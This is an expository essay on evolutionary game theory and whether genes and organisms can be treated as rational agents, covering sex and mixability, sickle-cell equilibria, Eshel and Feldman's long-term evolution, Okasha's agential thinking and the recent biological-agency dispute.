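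*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, contrasts sexual with asexual reproduction. In an asexual population, organisms with A₁ and B₁ would pass on the combination intact and eventually take over. Sex breaks up combinations, so selection favours alleles that do well on average with the partners available, a property the researchers call mixability. They see this as a clue to why sex is so common despite its disadvantages.

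Their result assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no overlap between generations and no new mutations. It also assumes that selection is weak, so all fitnesses are close to 1, and that the frequency of each combination of alleles is the product of the frequencies of its alleles.

Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, show that selection itself violates the last assumption by making some combinations of genes more common than chance would predict. In their example, two genes start out independent, but after one generation one combination has a share of 9.4 per cent instead of the expected 8.8 per cent. A theorem by Thomas Nagylaki shows that such departures stay small if selection is weak compared with the rate at which sex reshuffles the genes. Weak selection alone is not enough, and the errors can build up over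 generations.

Meir and Parkes repair the result by calculating an allele's payoff as its average fitness with the partners it actually has, rather than with all possible partners in proportion to their shares. If selection acts before the genes reshuffle, the multiplicative rule then gives the next generation's allele shares exactly, however strong selection is. But it does not give the combinations of alleles, which are also needed to predict the generation after that. Meir and Parkes compare the choice between the two averages to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on a correlation that one's act does not cause. Brian Skyrms raised the same issue about relatives who tend to behave alike.

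Meir and Parkes also object to the 2014 claim by Chastain and colleagues that each gene in effect maximises its cumulative fitness plus its entropy, a measure of how evenly its alleles share the population. They reply that the mathematics shows only that regret disappears. This happens whenever play settles at an equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee high fitness or diversity. If everyone in the example has A₂ and B₂, switching either gene alone to its other allele would not raise fitness, so regret is zero for both. Yet fitness stays at 1.05, although 1.10 is possible. In most of the populations that Meir and Parkes simulated with random fitnesses, the final combination was not the best one.

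The guarantee of diversity also fails. Chastain and colleagues proved in 2012 that many games of this kind have equilibria in which a large share of each gene's alleles survive. The example has such an equilibrium, where A₁ and B₁ each make up a third of their gene's alleles, but a small shift in these shares would move the population towards a single combination. As Meir and Parkes point out, population geneticists had already shown that weak selection leads to one surviving allele per gene, so entropy ends at zero.

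### When the best phenotype cannot breed true

Sickle-cell disease shows how inheritance can keep a human population from consisting entirely of its fittest type. Where malaria is common, people with one sickle-cell allele and one normal allele are better protected against it than people with two normal alleles, but two sickle-cell alleles cause a serious disease. Suppose for illustration that fitness is 0.9 with two normal alleles, 1 with one of each and 0.2 with two sickle-cell alleles. If the sickle-cell allele has a share *x*, its average payoff is (1 − *x*) + 0.2*x*, and the normal allele's is 0.9(1 − *x*) + *x*. The two payoffs are equal when *x* is one ninth, and average fitness is then about 0.91.

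As a game between alleles, this is another ordinary mixed equilibrium. It conflicts with the expectation that every organism will have the best available phenotype, meaning the best set of observable traits. Even if all parents had one allele of each kind, a quarter of their children would have two normal alleles and a quarter would have two sickle-cell alleles, giving the children an average fitness of 0.775.

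In cases like this, with a single gene, fair transmission and fixed fitnesses, average fitness never falls. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that it can fall when several genes interact. Suppose that two populations of equal size merge. Everyone in one has A₁ and B₁, everyone in the other has A₂ and B₂, and both types have a fitness of 1. The mixed combinations have a fitness of 0.5. After one round of random mating with free reshuffling of the two genes, a quarter of the offspring have a mixed combination, so average fitness drops from 1 to 0.875. Selection works against the mixed combinations, but sex keeps producing them. In some models with several genes, allele shares never settle.

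Results like Moran's led many population geneticists to doubt that organisms would evolve to maximise anything. The main reply comes from the biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who in the 1980s distinguished short-term from long-term evolution. In the short term, selection and reshuffling change the shares of existing alleles until these reach an equilibrium. In the long term, new mutations arise and may upset it. An equilibrium that is stable among the existing alleles can therefore still be invaded by new ones.

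Van Cleve explains how this rescues the ESS. Write *w*(*x*, *y*) for the fitness of an individual that behaves in way *x* among others that behave in way *y*. Suppose that a population with average behaviour *y* is at a short-term equilibrium, and a rare mutant allele arrives. Its carriers have various genes at other positions, so they may not all behave alike. Let *x* be their average behaviour once the mix of other genes among them has settled. Eshel and Feldman showed that the mutant allele then multiplies each generation by

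*w*(*x*, *y*) / *w*(*y*, *y*).

If this ratio is below 1 for every possible mutant, none can invade. This is also the condition for a strict ESS, which biologists can check without knowing anything about the genes. Eshel and Feldman proved that if an equilibrium resists all mutants, the behaviour it produces is an ESS. Conversely, if a short-term equilibrium produces an ESS, no mutant can invade it.

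Peter Hammerstein compared the process to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops that depend on genetic details, but mutations, like new passengers, can set it moving again. It stays only at a final stop where the phenotype is an equilibrium. In the sickle-cell example, a share of one ninth is a temporary stop. A new allele that gave a fitness of 1 in combination with any allele, including itself, would at first multiply by about 1.10 (1/0.91) each generation and eventually take over.

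The streetcar theory assumes that such mutations occur, but rarely enough for the population to settle down between them. Its proofs cover large, randomly mating populations in a constant environment, and they require fair transmission. The driving allele D, which is not transmitted fairly, can invade a population of perfectly adapted organisms because it multiplies by almost 1.8 when rare, although it gives its carriers no advantage. The theory therefore also depends on suppressors of such alleles.

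### Competition within a cell

Some researchers have extended the idea of players to molecules that do not reproduce. Bohl and colleagues describe a proposal that treats two binding proteins as players, each of which can be rigid or flexible. Two rigid proteins usually do not fit together, and two flexible ones form a complex without a definite shape. The best outcome is for one to be rigid and the other to adapt to it, which resembles the two pure equilibria of Hawk–Dove. But the payoff is how well the proteins fit together, rather than how many descendants they leave. Selection can still act on the genes that encode the proteins if the fit affects how well the organism reproduces. Bohl and colleagues accept that the theoretical basis is less clear for proteins than for cells or species.

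Similar doubts apply to models of gene regulation, the process by which genes increase or reduce one another's activity. *An omnidirectional visualization model of personalized gene regulatory networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compares the genes in a cell or tissue to species in an ecological community. Each gene's activity takes the place of a species' abundance, and genes "compete" or "cooperate" by inhibiting or promoting one another. An equation for each gene divides changes in its activity into a part that would occur in isolation and a part due to other genes. The researchers order their samples by the total activity of all the genes and study how each gene's activity changes with that total, rather than over time.

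The researchers applied the method to blood cells from 48 patients who had surgery to bypass blocked leg arteries with a vein graft. The operation succeeded in 35 of them. Samples from four dates provided 192 measurements of 1,870 genes. Such a model may help identify patterns of gene activity that accompany success or failure. But the researchers estimated the genes' effects on one another by fitting equations to the data. They did not calculate any gene's best response or test whether the observed activity was an equilibrium.

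Chen and colleagues say they chose evolutionary game theory because it does not require genes to be rational. But it does require that more successful strategies leave more copies, and a gene's activity does not measure how many copies it leaves. A skin cell and a liver cell in the same body contain almost exactly the same genes, regardless of how active each gene is. If one gene shuts down another in the liver and the animal survives longer as a result, both genes may leave more copies, even though the model would classify the first as inhibiting the second.

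## How far can organisms and genes be called rational agents?

Biologists often write that a gene "wants" to be copied or that a wasp "chooses" how many sons to have. In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober called the idea behind such talk the "heuristic of personification". According to the heuristic, natural selection will favour a trait over its alternatives if and only if a rational individual who wanted to maximise its fitness would choose that trait. If this were always true, a biologist could work out what will evolve by asking what she would do in the organism's place.

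### Deliberation and selection in a repeated game

Sober argued that the heuristic sometimes fails, and two of his counterexamples are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one, altruists tend to meet each other, so altruism spreads, even though a rational individual who takes her partner's act as given would be selfish. Sober conceded that this counterexample works only if a rational person never chooses a dominated act, which is false under some versions of decision theory.

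In the other, the same two players play a known number of rounds, say ten. In each round, mutual cooperation gives both players 2 and mutual defection gives both 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players who reason by backward induction, as in the centipede game, defect in the tenth round and therefore in every earlier one, so both end up with 0.

Now suppose that animals inherit their behaviour and that the population contains only two types. One always defects. The other plays "tit for tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, the row player gets:

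| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 0 |

If a share *q* of the population plays tit for tat, those players earn 21*q* − 1 on average and defectors earn 3*q*. When *q* is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent, tit for tat earns more and takes over the population. Selection then leads to cooperation in all ten rounds, whereas the reasoning players never cooperate.

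The results differ because a person who deliberates can consider acts that nobody has ever tried, but selection works only on variants that exist. In a population that plays tit for tat, everyone gets 20. A mutant that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth would get 21, so it would spread. Once everyone did this, they would get 18 each, and a new mutant that defected from the ninth round onwards would get 19. Further mutants could eventually bring the population to constant defection. But selection cannot skip a step. In the original tit-for-tat population, a mutant that defects from the ninth round onwards gets only 19, so it would not spread. If the mutant that defects only in the tenth round never appears, cooperation can last.

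One can defend the heuristic by limiting the imaginary chooser to the same two options that selection acts on and making her commit to one before the first round. She would then pick tit for tat if she expected more than one in 18 partners to play it. But the heuristic is less useful if biologists have to find out which variants exist before they can apply it.

### Unity of purpose

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) is about "agential thinking". According to the University of Bristol's summary of the book, this typically means treating an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal, such as reproduction, and treating its traits as strategies for achieving it.

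Okasha distinguishes this from treating natural selection itself as an agent, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chose the best design. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) agrees with Okasha that this second way of thinking probably does more harm than good, because it suggests that selection has an aim. The repeated game shows how that can mislead. Selection can replace a population whose members get 20 each with one whose members get nothing, one mutation at a time, but an agent that wanted animals to be fit would not do this. The philosopher Hannah Rubin, however, has defended thinking of selection as an agent.

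Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent if it has "unity of purpose". Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, so their functions should be "complementary rather than antagonistic". The idea comes from work on human agency. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) quotes the philosophers Kennett and Matthews (2003), who argued that an agent needs enough unity among its motives to do one thing rather than another, and enough unity over time to carry out plans. It is hard to describe a man who saves money every Monday and gambles it away every Friday as pursuing one financial goal.

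Conflict within an organism undermines its unity in a similar way. A driving allele spreads even though it lowers its carriers' fitness, so its effects do not serve the same goal as the carriers' other traits. When the maternal and paternal copies of a growth gene favour different growth rates, there may be no single rate that the foetus as a whole is "trying" to reach. Scott and West argue that other genes usually suppress such conflicts. If so, most organisms are unified enough for biologists to treat them as agents most of the time.

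The same criterion applies to groups. Economists treat a firm or a household as one decision-maker, which works if conflicts among its members are small. A beehive can also be treated as one agent, but Veit points out that this became useful only after biologists had done an enormous amount of research on how selection had shaped such colonies.

Whether an organism is an agent also depends on what "agent" means, and Okasha identifies four meanings. In the weakest sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour has an internal cause. A rat acts in this sense when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw. In artificial intelligence, an agent senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour in response, as even a thermostat does. In economics, an agent makes consistent choices. In the philosophy of mind, an agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions.

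A bacterium that swims towards oxygen is an agent in the first two senses. Some animals may meet the economist's standard, although hummingbirds and gray jays have failed consistency tests. Researchers disagree about whether any nonhuman species acts on intentions. Most genes barely qualify even in the weakest sense, because other molecules copy them and switch them on and off. The case for treating genes as agents therefore rests almost entirely on how well the comparison predicts which genes will spread.

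### Is the purpose real?

Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, distinguishes three views of purpose among evolutionary thinkers. The most sceptical is that of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1961 discussed why a warbler at his home in New Hampshire began to migrate on the night of 25 August. He thought the bird was carrying out a genetic programme that existed because its ancestors had reproduced successfully, and that it did not need a goal. The second view, which Woodford thinks is probably the most common in the philosophy of biology, is that purposes are not real but are a useful shorthand for complicated causes. Realists hold that natural selection gives organisms a real purpose, which is to maximise their fitness. Woodford counts Alan Grafen and the biologist Andy Gardner among the realists, but rejects the idea that reproduction is an organism's ultimate aim.

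However, in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a critical review of Okasha's book, Gardner (2019) defends agents mainly as a tool, arguing that scientists should judge a concept by the predictions it helps them make. To calculate the best value of a trait, a biologist has to decide for whom it is best and by what measure, which amounts to naming an agent and its goal. The agent may be a fiction, but models of rabbit populations also use fictions, such as fractions of a rabbit. Gardner adds that people find many logical problems easier when they involve agents with goals. A biologist can also use an optimum to predict how a trait will differ between species without believing that any species has reached it.

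Gardner relies on Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" to decide who the agent is. According to the theorem, the changes that selection makes in gene frequencies always raise average fitness, though other changes may lower it at the same time. Okasha objects that this does not guarantee well-adapted organisms. Gardner replies that the theorem matters because it shows that the agent is the individual organism and that its goal is fitness, or inclusive fitness if relatives interact. Okasha answers that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit sides with Okasha and notes that biologists' frequent talk of agents does not prove that it helps them. I think showing that it does would take predictions that biologists would have missed without such talk, not just a theorem.

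The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls his version of the method the "intentional stance". His instructions, which Veit quotes, are to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, a wasp that adds a few eggs to a host full of another mother's young should lay only sons if she "knows" about the earlier eggs and "wants" as many grandchildren as possible. The prediction may succeed even if she merely responds to some trace of those eggs.

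For Dennett, being an agent just means behaving in a way that this method reliably predicts. He thinks a thermostat and an adult human differ only in complexity, and he rejects any sharp line between real beliefs and "as if" beliefs. This makes him hard to classify. Woodford presents one of his closely related ideas as a useful shorthand, while Veit places him among those who think Darwin gave purpose a scientific basis.

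### The temptation to see agents

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he accepted that the view can be helpful, but warned that it tends to mislead people about how evolution works at a basic level, and that once people start thinking this way they find it hard to stop. Dennett replied that he had expected many embarrassing examples and found none in the book.

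Some psychological research supports the warning. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, and the viewers attributed intentions and goals to the shapes. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, describes anthropomorphism as a bias that leads people to see human-like minds where there are none. A biologist's feeling that an organism is trying to do something is therefore weak evidence that it is, although this bias does not make a calculated sex ratio wrong.

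The old belief that animals fight gently for the good of their species may be the kind of example Dennett wanted. It treats the species as an agent with an interest in survival, and it discouraged biologists from asking how restraint benefits the individual. Maynard Smith and Price corrected the mistake by treating individuals as players, so the example counts against choosing the wrong agent more than against agential thinking. Veit reports that the biologist Corina Tarnita urges researchers to avoid loaded language until they understand the system they are studying.

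### The recent dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers now argue that all organisms really are agents, and that evolutionary theory has neglected this. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its own structure and activities in response to conditions. They think the concept can fill gaps in gene-focused explanations, such as those of how new traits originate.

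In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the agency perspective as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they argue that "agency" is either a new name for something biologists already study or a vague power that explains nothing. To them, saying that an organism did something because of its agency is like explaining life by a "vital force". Sultan replies that they have misunderstood the proposal, which involves only physical processes and does not attribute conscious desires to organisms. She considers it a testable hypothesis that agency is widespread.

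When a hare runs from a fox, its genes have helped to build its brain and may have made it cautious, but they have not determined in advance whether it will dart left or right. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell concludes that the hare itself, rather than its genes, is a cause of what happens. DiFrisco answers that the hare's "decision" is a convenient name for a mechanism, which can respond to context and conflicting signals. Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just "a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity", the familiar ability to respond differently in different conditions.

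Organisms' behaviour can affect their evolution. If some animals start eating a new plant, for example, selection may begin to favour teeth or digestion that suit it. Biologists already study this effect as "behavioural drive", so it does not show that they need a further concept of agency. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter thinks that to make agency a scientific concept, researchers need to develop measures of its different dimensions. Until they do, it will be hard to test whether agency explains anything that plasticity does not.

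Researchers can apply game theory without settling this dispute, because inherited strategies can reach an equilibrium whether the animals are agents or automata. But treating players as if they were rational creates other problems.

### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

A theorist who can choose the payoffs freely can make any behaviour fit the model, as with refusals in the ultimatum game. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, therefore sees an advantage in the old economic assumption that people pursue material wealth. The assumption is too simple, but outsiders can measure what people earn, unlike their private satisfaction.

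Biologists can apply the same remedy by measuring fitness, or something closely related to it, separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Suppose that two wasp mothers share each host and that 40 per cent of their young are male, when Hamilton's formula predicts 25 per cent. A biologist could reconcile this with the model by proposing that young from neighbouring hosts mix before mating. The formula gives 40 per cent for five mothers, so the males would have to compete as if five mothers' broods had mixed. The biologist can test this new claim about the wasps' payoffs by watching where the males mate, and the explanation fails if they never leave the host.

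Independent measurement makes a model testable, but Sterelny's discussion of norms shows that it may not make the model a good explanation. In parts of East Asia, many parents have preferred sons even when women were scarce. A model that gives parents a strong preference for sons will predict their behaviour, and surveys might confirm the preference. But the model doesn't explain where the preference came from or why it lasts, which is what we most want to know. Fitness has an advantage here because the theory of natural selection explains why organisms tend to have traits that raise it.

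### Which player is the right one?

A biologist can often describe the same behaviour as a game between genes, organisms or groups. The choice of player matters when their interests differ. When two wasp mothers lay eggs on the same host, the predicted share of sons is 1/4 if each mother is the player and 3/14 if we follow copies of genes. The calculation for mothers also gives 3/14 if it weights sons and daughters by the genes they pass on. If the pair were the player, it would produce just enough sons to fertilise the daughters.

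Observations can help to decide whether to treat the group, the organism or the allele as the player. A group that maximised its output would produce very few sons however many mothers it contained, but in fig wasps the share of sons rises with the number of mothers. That counts against treating the group as the player. For a driving allele, treating alleles rather than organisms as the players gives the right prediction.

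Sometimes two choices of agent lead to the same predictions. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, Gardner considers it equally valid to treat the cell or the whole body as the agent, because the body's cells are clones and so what is best for the cell's genes is also best for the body.

Okasha wants the description to reflect how the trait evolved. He uses a traditional distinction between a fleet herd and a herd of fleet deer. Even if a herd benefits from being fast, speed may have evolved because it helped each deer escape, in which case it is an adaptation of individuals, not of the herd. Gardner's standard is enough if we only want to predict how fast the deer will be. Okasha's distinction matters if we want to know whether the deer would have evolved their speed if they hadn't lived in herds.

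Even "the gene" can refer to different players. Dawkins's selfish gene is an allele, which may exist in many bodies at once. Gardner prefers to treat each physical piece of DNA as a miniature organism that maximises its inclusive fitness by helping other pieces that may carry the same allele. Gardner argues that biologists speak of genes from the father and genes from the mother as having different interests, and only a physical piece of DNA comes from one particular parent. Haig's conditional strategies deal with the same problem while keeping alleles as players. Both approaches can explain why the maternal and paternal copies of a growth gene behave differently, so the conflict between them gives us little reason to prefer either approach.

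### What a correct prediction leaves open

An equilibrium prediction can be right without showing what produced the behaviour. Bhui and colleagues list six processes that can make behaviour adaptive: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. According to Sterelny, defenders of economic models accept that correct predictions don't identify the process, and take the models to describe people's stable dispositions in important and familiar situations, not how their minds work. On this view, people may rely on a mix of rules of thumb that work well in daily life but fail in an unusual experiment.

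Changing the payoffs can help separate these processes. Suppose an animal plays Hawk half the time, which is the equilibrium when the food adds 2 to its payoff and an injury subtracts 4. If the food's value rises to 3, the equilibrium rises to three-quarters. An animal with a fixed rule will keep playing Hawk half the time, while one that works out the equilibrium will change at once. But an animal could also have inherited a rule such as "fight more often over larger meals", if meal sizes varied in its ancestors' lives. It may also learn the new rate by trial and error over many contests, as the monkeys did against the computer.

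New situations are therefore the best place to look for reasoning, and several models suggest that reasoning is also most useful there. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, study players who face a growing set of games. They argue that players who can attribute preferences to others can adjust efficiently to new games. With ten possible outcomes, there are 10,000 ways to fill the four cells of a two-by-two game, so a player who learned how to behave in each game separately would have a great deal to learn. But there are only 45 pairs of outcomes, and a player who knows which outcome her opponent prefers in each pair knows how he ranks the outcomes in all 10,000 games.

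*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes the related argument that keeping many special rules can reduce fitness more than using one general method of maximising utility. If each rule reduces fitness by one unit and the general method reduces it by eight, an animal that needs more than eight rules does better with the general method. Selection could then favour animals that really maximise a utility function, which may include concern for others. Whether it does depends on the actual reductions in fitness, and a species that meets the same few situations in every generation would do better with simple rules.

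*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) presents a model player for a world in which every game is different. Tit for tat is of little use there, because the partner's previous move may not exist in the next game. The model player instead infers what others want and believe from how they act. It values their payoffs only to the extent that it infers they are cooperating in the same way. Simulations with such players can show that reasoning about others would support cooperation, but not that any particular animal reasons like this.

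To find out whether an animal is reasoning, an experimenter would have to give it a game unlike any that it or its ancestors had played, and watch its first attempts, before it could learn from the results. A sensible change in its behaviour when only its opponent's payoffs changed would be a sign of reasoning, provided that it had some way of knowing those payoffs. Equilibrium play would be the wrong standard, since people often fail to meet it in unfamiliar games.
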